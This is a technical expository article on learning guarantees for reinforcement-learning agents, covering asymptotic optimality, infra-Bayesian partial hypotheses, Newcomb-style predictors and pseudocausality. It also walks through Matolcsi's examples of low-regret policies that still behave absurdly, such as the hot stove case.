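Randomised policies can meet the strong standard because they can explore for ever while the probability of exploring goes to zero. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) prove this for an agent called Inq in all environments with computable probabilities, provided that the agent's horizon stays bounded. Inq considers informative expeditions of every length and is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. It decides at every step whether to continue, and each step of a three-step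 expedition has a probability of at most 1/36, so Inq rarely completes one. If it committed to long expeditions, its expected reward would keep dropping sharply.

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study a Thompson sampling agent that draws an environment and commits to its optimal policy for a full planning horizon before drawing again. They prove that the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. The chance of drawing an environment does not vanish while that environment stays plausible, so the agent keeps trying the policies that are optimal in plausible environments and learns what those policies actually lead to.

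Thompson sampling does not meet the strong standard. In one example from Leike and colleagues, the agent draws a false environment in which the best plan is to make two exploratory moves. After the first move, the best course is to turn back, but the agent makes the second move anyway. With a discount factor of 0.9, this mistake leaves the agent's value at least 0.045 below the optimum, and it happens infinitely often. Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling meets the weak standard, although Cohen and colleagues cite their paper as proof that it does.

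Recoverability links asymptotic optimality to regret. Leike and colleagues use a discounted version of the condition, which compares an agent that has acted optimally from the start with one that has followed any other policy until round $t$. The difference between the expected values that the two can still achieve must go to zero as $t$ grows. If the environment is recoverable in this sense, the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, then every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has vanishing average regret. Thompson sampling therefore learns every countable class of such environments.

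This version of recoverability requires the agent to recover within its horizon. The bonus environments don't meet this requirement, because after $t$ rounds of $a$, unlocking the bonus takes more than $t$ rounds, which is eventually longer than the horizon.

The condition is very strict with a constant discount factor. The horizon stays the same, so recovery has to get faster as the agent ages, and even a communicating process can fail to meet it. Leike and colleagues suggest discount weights of $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ instead. At round 10,000, 99 per cent of the remaining weight falls in about the next 940 rounds, and at round one million, in about the next 9,200. With a growing horizon like this, every communicating process with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent can't see the state.

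The converse of the theorem, that vanishing average regret implies asymptotic optimality in mean, is false. Suppose one lever always gives 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses only 20 units of reward in the first million rounds, and its average regret tends to 0. But with a constant discount factor $\gamma$, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is at least $1-\gamma$ at each of those pulls, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

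### Learning against an adversary

Some of these results extend to partial hypotheses. An infra-bandit is a partial hypothesis that assigns each action a credal set that stays the same in every round. With finitely many actions and bounded rewards, every class of infra-bandits is learnable by the rule for ordinary bandits.

Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a value of $V$. Then some action has an expected reward of at least $V$ every time it is tried, whatever the adversary does. By a version of the law of large numbers, for any $\varepsilon>0$, that action's average reward eventually stays above $V-\varepsilon$ with high probability. The agent's favourite is the action with the highest average, so its average is at least as high. If the adversary makes the favourite worse, its average falls until another action overtakes it. Adding up the rewards action by action shows that the agent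 gets almost $V$ per round or more, apart from a small loss from exploration.

For example, suppose lever A guarantees an average of 0.6 per round and lever B only 0.3. The adversary lets B give 0.9 per round for 1,000 rounds to attract the agent, then lowers it to 0.3. The agent switches to A only when B's average has fallen to 0.6, which takes another 1,000 rounds. Over the 2,000 rounds it collects about 1,200, the amount A guaranteed. An agent that switched as soon as B dropped would have collected about 1,500, but regret here is measured against the guaranteed value.

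Kosoy has proved a similar result for finite infra-POMDPs, which are partial hypotheses with finitely many hidden states. (POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process.) Each state determines what the agent observes, and each combination of state and action has a credal set of distributions over the next state. A class of these hypotheses is learnable if every hypothesis in it is communicating, which here means that for every two states the agent has a policy that gets from the first to the second with probability 1, whatever the adversary picks from the credal sets.

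A hypothesis is communicating only if the agent can get from any state to any other whichever distributions the adversary chooses from the credal set. Suppose each attempt to leave the bad room succeeds with a probability between 0 and 0.5. The adversary can choose 0, so the room is a trap. If the probability instead lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the agent gets out after at most ten attempts on average. Vaguer hypotheses are therefore less likely to be communicating, even when the real environment has no traps.

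Regret in hindsight would again be too strict a standard. Jaksch and colleagues cite a result showing that, in Markov decision processes, an opponent who picks the rewards in response to the learner's history can make this regret grow in proportion to time.

Some hypotheses that are not communicating can also be learned. If a lever gives 1 with probability at least 0.8, the adversary can make it give 1 every time, so the agent may never reach a state in which it observes a 0. This infra-bandit is not communicating, but it is easy to learn. Traps don't always prevent learning. If an action is fatal under every hypothesis in a class, the agent can avoid that action and learn about the rest.

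Kosoy considers it fairly clear that some no-traps condition is sufficient for learning partial hypotheses in general. Nobody has found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient when the agent has a single life. For tasks made of separate rounds, Appel and Kosoy's coefficient comes close to providing one. The single-life problem is hard even without an adversary. Ryabko and Hutter noted in 2008 that it was unsolved for passive environments, where the agent's actions don't affect what it observes.

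## Can a hypothesis about responses to the agent's policy be refuted?

The environments discussed so far respond only to what the agent did. Some environments also contain something that predicts the agent, such as a person who knows it well or a computer that can simulate it. What the agent observes may then depend on what it would do in situations that never arise. Although an adversary that reacts only to the past can't invalidate the betting test, a predictor can make a false hypothesis impossible to refute from the agent's record.

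### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars. A predictor called Omega has already put 1 million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If Omega is always right, agents that take only the opaque box get 1 million dollars and agents that take both get 1,000 dollars.

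Philosophers disagree about the right choice because the contents are fixed before the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always adds 1,000 dollars. Causal decision theorists consider only what an action brings about, so they recommend taking both. Evidential decision theorists treat the action as evidence about what is in the box, so they recommend taking one.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy describes a related problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for 100 dollars if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent a million dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay gains 499,950 dollars on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses it 100 dollars.

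Kosoy treats prediction as a special case of an environment too complex for the agent to describe fully. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) explains why. If Omega has a perfect model of an agent called Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself. Bob therefore needs a partial hypothesis about Omega.

The same article gives an example of an agent that overlooks a predictor. Bob thinks yes and no are equally likely to be the correct answer to each of two questions. Omega asks him one of them, and he gains 1.10 dollars if he answers correctly and loses 1 dollar if he doesn't. But Omega knows the answers and can predict Bob's, so it asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is wrong three times out of four and loses 0.475 dollars per round on average. His assumption of even odds is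 easy to refute, since a Sceptic who bets against it can expect a capital of 20 after about 23 rounds.

### Hypotheses about whole policies

*Belief functions and decision theory* (2020), part of the series of posts that introduced infra-Bayesianism, represents a predictor's responses with a belief function. This is a hypothesis $\Theta$ that assigns to every policy $\pi$ a set $\Theta(\pi)$ of probability distributions over whole histories. We can take $\Theta(\pi)$ to be a credal set. (The full theory also attaches a weight and an amount of guaranteed reward to each distribution, which it needs for updating.)

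In Newcomb's problem, the policy of taking one box leads to the history "takes one, gets a million", and the policy of taking both leads to "takes both, gets 1,000". Brittany Gelb points out in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (2025) that the problem is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which the action determines the payout. The agent sees what is in the opaque box only after choosing, so Sceptic can bet on the contents as before. If an agent takes both boxes and finds the million even once, this refutes, at every level, the claim that Omega is always right.

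### Exploring in front of a predictor

The infra-Bayesian series allows only deterministic policies, which fix one action after each history. Diffractor (Alex Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy explain in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) that a randomised policy assumes a source of random bits that the rest of the world can neither read nor influence. A deterministic agent can still consult a random number generator, but the generator is then part of the environment, and the hypothesis has to allow for it being biased, insecure or missing.

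Random exploration can mislead an agent when the environment responds to its policy. Suppose an agent takes one box in 99 per cent of rounds and both in a random 1 per cent. Omega knows these percentages but not the individual draws, so it fills the opaque box in 99 per cent of rounds, independently of the agent's draw. The agent gets 990,000 dollars on average when it takes one box and 991,000 when it takes both, so taking both seems better. But these trials measure the value of taking both boxes only for an agent that nearly always takes one. If the agent adopts taking both as its policy, Omega stops filling the box and the agent gets 1,000 dollars per round.

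If the environment can also read the individual draws, it can treat trials differently from deliberate choices. For example, a lever might succeed 80 per cent of the time in trials and 20 per cent of the time once the agent relies on it. The claim that the lever always succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time will usually survive any number of trials, but Sceptic can refute it after about four deliberate pulls. The opposite case is worse, because if the lever fails in trials but would succeed for an agent that relied on it, the agent has no reason to start relying on it and never finds out.

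Bets on the result of each action remain valid, but the agent can no longer infer from its trials how well a different policy would do. Reweighting the record doesn't help, because it works only if an action has the same results whichever policy led to it.

### Pseudocausality

Some hypotheses about predictors can still be tested from the record alone. The relevant condition is pseudocausality. Let $F(\pi)$ be the set of histories that policy $\pi$ can produce, and let $\mathrm{supp}(m)$ be the set of histories to which the distribution $m$ gives positive probability. For complete policies and ordinary probability distributions, the definition in *Belief functions and decision theory* is that for all policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

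$$m\in\Theta(\pi)\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{supp}(m)\subseteq F(\pi')\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\in\Theta(\pi').$$

In words, if two policies differ only in situations that never arise under $m$, the hypothesis must allow $m$ for both or for neither.

Suppose the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of short episode, and Sceptic sees only what happens. Sceptic doesn't know what the agent would have done in other situations, so a legitimate bet must have an expected payoff of at most 1 under every distribution that the hypothesis allows for any policy. Suppose also that the agent's policy is $\pi'$ and its histories follow a distribution $m$ outside $\Theta(\pi')$, so the hypothesis is false.

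If the hypothesis allows $m$ for some other policy, every legitimate bet has an expected payoff of at most 1 under $m$, so Sceptic refutes the false hypothesis at level $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, however many episodes there are. Such a case is possible for every hypothesis that violates pseudocausality.

If the hypothesis is pseudocausal, this can't happen. No policy's credal set contains $m$, and $m$ isn't a mixture of distributions from several of these sets. Each distribution in such a mixture would give positive probability only to histories that $\pi'$ can produce, so it would belong to $\Theta(\pi')$, and by convexity so would $m$. With finitely many possible histories, the hyperplane argument from the passive case then gives a bet that makes money on average. Sceptic can therefore detect every such error without knowing how the agent would have acted elsewhere exactly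 when the hypothesis is pseudocausal.

### When both boxes are transparent

Suppose the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. Omega puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if the agent saw the million in it. If Omega always predicts correctly, the hypothesis allows one history for each policy.

| Choice if the box is full | Choice if it is empty | History allowed | Payout in dollars |
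|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | Full, takes one | 1,000,000 |
| One | Both | Full, takes one | 1,000,000 |
| Both | One | Empty, takes one | 0 |
| Both | Both | Empty, takes both | 1,000 |

This hypothesis violates pseudocausality. It allows the history "empty, takes both" for the policy in the last row but not for the policy in the second row, which could also produce that history because it takes both boxes when the second box is empty.

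Suppose the agent follows the policy in the second row, but the box is always empty. The hypothesis is false, because a perfect Omega would have filled the box. Yet every round looks the same as it would if Omega were perfect and the agent would have taken both boxes on seeing a full one. Sceptic's payoff can't exceed 1 on any of the three histories in the table. It can exceed 1 only if the agent sees a full box and takes both, which this agent never does, so Sceptic's capital never rises above 1.

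Someone who had read the agent's code could refute the hypothesis after one round, because they would know that Omega should have filled the box. The agent's actions and observations don't contain this evidence, and exploring can't produce it. The agent can try taking one box when the second is empty, but that doesn't show what it would do if the second were full.

Gelb also describes a version without this problem. Omega leaves the second box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the second box if it is empty and both if it is full, which earns 1,001,000 dollars. If Omega mispredicts how this agent would respond to an empty second box, it leaves that box empty. The agent then takes only that box and can see that the prediction was wrong.

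*Belief functions and decision theory* distinguishes two kinds of problem involving a perfect predictor. If the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, the predictor causes no difficulty, because a wrong prediction puts the agent in that situation, where it can prove the predictor wrong. The difficulty arises when the agent has to give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, because a wrong prediction then keeps the agent out of it. Counterfactual mugging and the original Newcomb's problem are pseudocausal, as is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem if Omega has some chance of filling the box by mistake.

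The theory also requires that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. Omega is allowed to fill the box only if it predicts that the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not to require that the agent do so forever. Requiring this forever would also be a problem for testing, because even if an agent had taken one box a million times and found it empty every time, Omega could have correctly predicted that the agent would later take both.

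### The Nirvana device

An ordinary environment responds to histories and actions, not to policies. The Nirvana device therefore represents a predictor as a set of ordinary environments, each with a different predicted policy built in. If the agent departs from the prediction, it enters Nirvana, an imaginary outcome with infinite reward that ends the history. The adversary picks an environment from the set to minimize the agent's reward, so it avoids Nirvana by picking one whose prediction is correct.

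In the original Newcomb's problem, the set contains two environments. In one, taking one box gives a million dollars and taking both boxes leads to Nirvana. In the other, taking both boxes gives 1,000 dollars and taking one box leads to Nirvana. Against an agent that takes one box, the adversary has to choose the first environment, so the agent is guaranteed a million dollars. An agent that takes both boxes is guaranteed only 1,000 dollars.

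The device does not work with randomised policies. An agent that tossed a coin would have a positive chance of acting differently from either prediction, so its expected reward would be infinite whatever the adversary did.

Nirvana never occurs in reality, and it doesn't protect a hypothesis from refutation. If the agent takes both boxes and finds a million in the opaque one, the hypothesis is refuted immediately, because neither environment allows that observation. Sceptic can also assign a payoff of zero to Nirvana without losing anything. In effect, adding Nirvana turns "Omega predicts correctly" into the claim that a visible misprediction never happens.

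With two transparent boxes and a perfect Omega, the agent can't observe the misprediction. The adversary can choose an environment where Omega predicts that the agent would take both boxes if both were full. Omega then leaves one box empty, so the agent never gets the chance to act against the prediction. The agent is guaranteed only 1,000 dollars, whether or not it would take just one box if both were full.

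Now suppose that Omega fills the box by mistake in 1 per cent of the rounds in which it predicts that the agent would take both. If the adversary mispredicts an agent that would take one, that agent has a 1 per cent chance of reaching Nirvana. In a single round, a finite reward of about 100 million dollars would be enough to deter the adversary from mispredicting. The reward has to be larger when the chance of a mistake is smaller, which is why the theory makes it infinite, but even an infinite reward has no effect if the chance is zero.

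For pseudocausal hypotheses, *Belief functions and decision theory* proves that adding Nirvana gives an equivalent hypothesis built from ordinary environments, and that removing it gives back the original. It offers two repairs for hypotheses that aren't pseudocausal. One is to suppose that a coin sometimes reverses the agent's intended action, and that Omega knows about the coin and responds to it. Every wrong prediction then has some chance of leading to a situation where the agent's intention contradicts it. This repair works by adding the agent's intentions to the evidence. The other repair treats the situation that would expose Omega as possible but with infinitesimal probability. This lets the agent choose the right policy, but it doesn't help Sceptic, because an event of infinitesimal probability can't be expected to appear in any record.

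### Learning from repeated predictions

The analysis in *Belief functions and decision theory* assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. Gelb instead considers an agent that faces the same problem repeatedly, and she replaces Nirvana with missing probability. Her hypotheses use contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than 1. A branch in which the agent departs from the predicted policy is a logical contradiction, and its probability disappears. Losses lie between 0 and 1, and the adversary maximizes the expected loss, so it gains nothing from a branch that has disappeared.

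In the transparent problem with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, let 1,001,000 dollars count as a loss of 0 and nothing as a loss of 1, so that 1,000 dollars is a loss of about 0.999. Suppose the agent would take one box from a full pair, but the adversary predicts in every round that it would take both. After $n$ rounds, the average loss per round that the adversary can inflict in this way is

$$0.999\times 0.99^{\,n}.$$

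This is 0.989 for one round, 0.37 for 100 rounds and 0.05 for 299.

The shrinking factor $0.99^n$ in Gelb's formula is one divided by Sceptic's capital after $n$ empty boxes in a row, if Sceptic uses the following bet. The bet multiplies capital by $1/0.99$ if the box is empty, leaves it unchanged if the agent takes one box from a full pair, and reduces it to zero if the agent takes both from a full pair. It is fair for every policy. An agent that would take one box should always see a full pair, so its choice leaves capital unchanged. For an agent that would take both, the expected factor is $0.99\times(1/0.99)+0.01\times 0=1$. Capital passes 20 after 299 empty boxes in a row. If Omega never made mistakes, an empty box would multiply capital by exactly 1, and neither the capital nor the loss would ever change.

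The adversary could mispredict for a while and then stop. By the same calculation, this adds at most about 37 rounds' worth of loss, however long the run is. The average loss therefore approaches 0.001, the loss from getting a million every round, and taking one box from a full pair becomes the best policy.

Gelb's theorem generalizes this to repeated problems with episodes of fixed length. Her version of pseudocausality concerns only optimal policies. There must be an optimal policy such that every other policy whose histories it could have produced is also optimal. If this holds, the best loss the agent can guarantee under her model approaches the best possible loss against the actual predictor as the discount factor approaches 1. Policies that are nearly optimal under the model are also nearly optimal in the actual problem. An agent with low regret under the model must therefore learn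 to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

The theorem doesn't cover the transparent problem with a perfect Omega, where taking one box when both are full gives a loss of 0 but the model guarantees only a loss of 0.999. An agent can keep expecting an empty box forever and still have zero regret under the model. The theorem also applies to only one problem at a time, so it doesn't show which classes of policy-dependent hypotheses are learnable.

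### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent stores a finite list of weighted distributions, updates them after each observation, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. As expected, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four ordinary two-armed bandits when it stored a single hypothesis.

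For Newcomb's problem, they put 1 dollar in the transparent box and 10 in the opaque one. Unlike the original theory, they allow randomised policies. The agent takes one box with probability $p$, and a predictor of accuracy $a$ reads $p$ and predicts one box with probability $p(2a-1)+1-a$. The expected reward is

$$10\,\big[p(2a-1)+1-a\big]+(1-p),$$

which rises with $p$ if $a$ is above 0.55 and falls if it is below. In simulations the agent took one box above this threshold and both below it, which is optimal. But the programmers had given it the payouts and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no hypothesis to refute.

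In another task, the first arm's success rate could vary between 0.3 and 0.7 in each round, and the second arm's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees a success rate of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the actual environment, which is a stricter standard than the guaranteed value. The agent's regret can be at most 0.3 per round, while an agent whose prior favours the first arm can have a regret of 0.5. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep pulling it even if the first arm did better for a long time, because its only hypothesis was that the success rates lay within those two intervals.

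The last task, which involves learning, has two arms, one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents, which either choose greedily or use Thompson sampling, assign a probability to the world being risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent does not. The table shows the agents' regret and how often they received the −1,000 reward.

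| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Greedy, correct prior | 9.6 | 144 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Thompson, correct prior | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65.0% |
| 99% | Thompson, prior of 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
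| 1% | Greedy, correct prior | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson, correct prior | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy agent with the correct prior. When the world was almost certainly safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the greedy agent's. Pulling the poorer arm in a safe world loses 0.4 on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. Because the agent avoided the better arm, it missed the trials that could have refuted its suspicion.

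Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. The program handles only small sets of hypotheses, finitely many outcomes and stateless problems, in which each round is a single choice. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent must observe the boxes before it acts, so the experiments do not include a case where a wrong prediction could stay hidden.

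## What bad behaviour do the guarantees still allow?

A regret bound limits how much total reward an agent loses if some hypothesis in its class is true. It doesn't determine individual actions, and it guarantees nothing if every hypothesis in the class is false. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory for agents that cannot assume their class contains the environment. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi examines how far the theory succeeds and constructs policies that satisfy the regret bounds but still behave absurdly.

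### Failing on a single pattern

In Matolcsi's first example, the agent plays X or Y in each round and then sees a bit. Whatever the bit is, playing X gives a loss of 0 and playing Y gives a loss of 1. Y is therefore a dominated action, meaning some other action is better whatever the agent observes. The bits don't depend on the agent's actions, so the agent should always play X.

Suppose the agent's class contains every bandit, and its policy is to play Y until a bit breaks the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, then play X forever. In a bandit, the bits that follow Y are independent draws with fixed probabilities, so the pattern soon breaks. The agent plays Y twice on average if both bits are equally likely, and fewer than 2.2 times on average in any bandit, so its average regret over a million rounds is negligible. But in an environment where the bits do follow the pattern, the agent plays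 Y in every round.

A Sceptic who bets on alternating bits refutes any given bandit at the 5 per cent level within five rounds. So the agent keeps playing Y long after it has evidence against all its hypotheses. The regret bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies only if one of those hypotheses is true.

The pattern need not be exact. The agent could play Y until the number of repeated bits exceeds the square root of the number of rounds, which allows 100 repeats in 10,000 rounds, and then switch to X for good. The switch has to be permanent. Matolcsi's version, which also limits the difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s, lets the agent return to Y whenever the record is back within the limits. This version has high regret in the bandit where X always gives 0 and Y always gives 1, because the agent's own switching makes the bits alternate most of the time and the agent plays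 Y in only about half the rounds.

A larger class removes this particular failure. A process with two hidden states can produce alternating bits, so an agent with low regret on all communicating processes with finitely many states has to stop playing Y when it sees alternating bits. But the same failure can occur with other sequences. Matolcsi uses a sequence whose bits are 1 in square-free positions (those not divisible by any square above 1, such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10) and 0 elsewhere. For any given process with finitely many states, the chance that its bits match this sequence goes to zero as the sequence gets longer. The agent can therefore play Y for as long as the bits match the sequence and still have low regret on the whole class.

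If the agent failed only on some random string, it would almost certainly never encounter that string. But the square-free sequence follows a simple rule, so a real environment might well produce it.

### What partial hypotheses add

Now suppose each 1 adds 10 to the agent's loss, on top of the loss of 1 for playing Y. The agent's class consists of partial hypotheses, and an adversary picks the distributions.

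Infra-bandits alone don't prevent the failure on alternating bits. To keep the pattern going, the adversary must be able to produce either bit at will. An adversary that can do this does more harm by always giving a 1, so that the agent loses 10 per round, than by alternating, so that it loses 5 from the bits and 1 from Y. If the adversary can't produce the bits at will, the pattern breaks. For example, if a 1 follows Y with probability at most 0.99, the pattern lasts no more than 200 rounds on average. The failure therefore adds almost nothing to the agent's regret under any of these hypotheses.

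The policy needs two changes for this argument to cover all infra-bandits. The agent must occasionally try X when the next bit in the pattern is a 1, and it must follow a sound learning rule once the pattern breaks. Matolcsi's simpler policy has high regret if, for example, X always gives 0 and Y may give anything.

Partial hypotheses do help with the square-free sequence. For example, a process with finitely many states can represent the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, while the adversary chooses the rest. This hypothesis is true of the square-free sequence. The table compares two ways the adversary could treat an agent that plays Y on the square-free sequence and X otherwise.

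| Adversary's choice | Share of 1s | Loss per round from 1s | Loss per round from Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 wherever the hypothesis allows it | 0.667 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| The square-free sequence | 0.608 | 6.08 | 1 | 7.08 |

The adversary gives up about 0.59 per round in 1s by producing the square-free sequence, and gains 1 from the agent's mistake. An agent that always plays X loses at most 6.67, so the failing agent's regret is about 0.41 per round. An agent with low regret on this hypothesis can't fail this way.

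The agent can still behave badly in a milder way. If it plays Y in 59 per cent of the rounds on the square-free sequence, it loses 6.67 per round in total and has no regret. Adding the hypothesis that every 25th bit is also 0 reduces this share to 32 per cent, and adding the same hypothesis for every 49th bit reduces it to 19 per cent. An agent with low regret on all hypotheses of this kind can play Y only in a share of rounds that approaches zero.

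Matolcsi sees this as the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning. A fairly small class of partial hypotheses might approximate every environment the agent is likely to meet closely enough to rule out serious failures. The approximation fails for environments whose regularities the class can't express. For example, some computable sequences contain every pattern of bits exactly as often as coin tosses do. The only finite-state hypotheses that are true of such a sequence place no limits on the bits, so the agent can guarantee only a loss of 10 per round. It actually loses only 5 from the bits, so it may play Y in nearly every round without regret.

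### The right number of correct guesses

*A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) gives a version in which the agent guesses each bit. Suppose the adversary knows the agent's deterministic policy. Under the hypothesis that every fourth bit is 0, the agent can guarantee that a quarter of its guesses are right by guessing 0 in those positions. Yet on the square-free sequence, an agent with low regret may guess 1 every time. It would get 61 per cent of the bits right, far more than the guaranteed quarter, but would get every fourth bit wrong.

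Matolcsi would have liked a guarantee that the agent learns the fourth bits. By his account, Kosoy doesn't think this goal is more natural, because what matters is how well the agent does overall. A reply to the article adds that a wrong guess might make other bits easier to guess. That is a good reason not to demand correct guesses in every environment, but in this one the agent gains nothing from the wrong guesses. It would get 86 per cent right by guessing 0 in every fourth position and 1 elsewhere.

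### False promises

Many policies have low regret, so considering only the best policy for a given prior might rule out the odd ones. A Bayes-optimal policy minimizes the expected loss, averaged over the hypotheses by their prior weights. Matolcsi shows that such a policy never plays a dominated action if the bits are independent of the agent's actions under every hypothesis and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence of bits a positive probability. Under these conditions, replacing the dominated action Y with X in any situation lowers the expected loss.

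The first condition is strong, because an agent usually has to consider that its actions might matter. Suppose again that playing Y costs 1 and each 1 among the bits costs 10, and that the actions in fact have no effect on the bits. The agent experiments for a while and finds no connection. Then it notices that the bits spell out, in Morse code, a promise of 1,000 rounds of 0s if it plays Y until round 1,000. The agent complies, but the 0s don't come. The bits then spell out an apology and a promise of 10,000 rounds of 0s if it plays Y until round 10,000.

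Whether the agent complies again depends on its prior. Suppose that for every $n$ it gives a fairly high weight to the hypothesis that such messages appear until round $10^n$ and that the promise is then kept. Suppose also that the messages are very improbable under all its other hypotheses. A broken promise refutes one of these hypotheses, but the next message makes the next one probable. If its probability is at least one half, the agent in round $t$ weighs a loss of 1 now against an even chance of avoiding a loss of 10 by about round $10t$. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, playing Y is worthwhile if

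$$5\,\gamma^{9t}>1,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad t<\frac{\ln 5}{9\,(1-\gamma)}\approx\frac{0.18}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9999$, the planning horizon is about 10,000 rounds, and the agent falls for the messages for about 1,800 of them. Raising $\gamma$ doesn't help, because the number of wasted rounds grows in proportion to the horizon. For every $\gamma$ close to 1, the wasted rounds account for about 16 per cent of the total discount weight.

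None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap. Under each one, the agent's actions have consequences for a limited time, which becomes negligible as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The class is learnable, and the Bayes-optimal policy learns it. The agent does badly because the environment that keeps making false promises is not in the class. Matolcsi argues that a prior over partial hypotheses can lead to the same result if the prior favours hypotheses under which the adversary has to announce its promises and keep them.

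The prior in this example is contrived, since an agent might equally expect a reward for ignoring the messages. Some evidence suggests that an agent with a more natural prior would resist them. Matolcsi cites *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, a 2011 paper by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about a predictor with a universal prior. If every even bit is 0, the probability that a normalized version of this predictor assigns to the correct even bits approaches 1, even if the odd bits follow no computable rule and could contain any message. The paper left open whether the predictor learns the right probability if each even bit is 0 only 80 per cent of the time. The paper does not cover agents that choose actions, and Matolcsi is unsure whether such an agent would learn to play X, because the prospect of a large future reward could still tempt it.

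### The hot stove

Matolcsi's best-known example works with an ordinary sequence and an ordinary prior. An agent has touched a hot stove many times and burnt its hand every time. Suppose a burn is a loss of 1, and everything else can cause a loss of between 0 and 10 per round. The agent's best hypothesis is that the stove always burns and that anything else may happen. The adversary then sets the loss from everything else to 10, so the best the agent can guarantee is a loss of 10 per round, by not touching the stove.

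Now the weather is pleasant and other things go well for reasons the agent can't explain, so it loses only 4 per round from everything else. An agent that touches the stove every round loses 5 per round, which is less than 10, so it has no regret.

More generally, let $G$ be the average loss from everything else in the worst case that the hypothesis allows, $g$ the actual loss, and $s$ the share of rounds in which the agent touches the stove. Low regret requires only that

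$$g+s\le G,$$

apart from a vanishing error. The agent can spend its unexplained good luck, $G-g$, on burning its hand. In the square-free example, the corresponding allowance was 0.59. Appel and Kosoy also measure regret against the guaranteed value, so their bound leaves the same room.

The agent still remembers everything it has learned. Its hypothesis about the stove is still true, and someone betting against it would be unlikely ever to get rich. But an adversary that could make everything go badly would never be so generous, so a policy can respond to generosity in almost any way without changing its worst case. Matolcsi imagines the agent reasoning that it has no plan for such an unlikely situation and "might as well celebrate by touching the hot stove".

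He concedes that the story is somewhat unfair. If another hypothesis in the class explains most of the good luck, $G$ is close to $g$ and the agent can get burned only a few times. One proposed remedy is to include, for many values of $c$, hypotheses under which the stove burns and everything else has an average loss of at most $c$ per round. With values of $c$ in steps of 0.1, the agent could touch the stove in at most about a tenth of the rounds.

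The difficulty is with the words "on average". A hypothesis can limit the losses in every block of a fixed length, such as ten or a thousand rounds, but if good and bad periods alternate and keep getting longer, the environment eventually violates every such limit. An average over the agent's whole life would avoid this problem, but that average depends on the discount factor, and the definition of learnability requires the hypotheses to stay the same as the discount factor approaches 1.

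Matolcsi shows what goes wrong if hypotheses may change with the agent's planning horizon. Suppose a hypothesis says that the stove burns the agent for half that horizon and then turns things to gold. The agent can test this only by touching the stove for that long, which is a terrible waste if the hypothesis is false. If the number of burns were fixed at 1,000, the test would take up only a small part of a sufficiently patient agent's horizon.

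### Is the agent only exploring?

Kosoy's first reply, in the comments on Matolcsi's article, is that the agent touches the stove to investigate hypotheses under which touching it is sometimes good. An agent that never investigated such hypotheses could not learn. Touching the stove looks foolish, but early chemists' experiments may have looked foolish too, and they led to fertilizers and medicines.

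Matolcsi replied that this differs from ordinary exploration because the agent has already explored the stove, and the results would normally be enough to keep it away. The agent loses its guarantee because of events unrelated to the stove, such as the weather. He accepts that this may be unavoidable, but still finds it weird.

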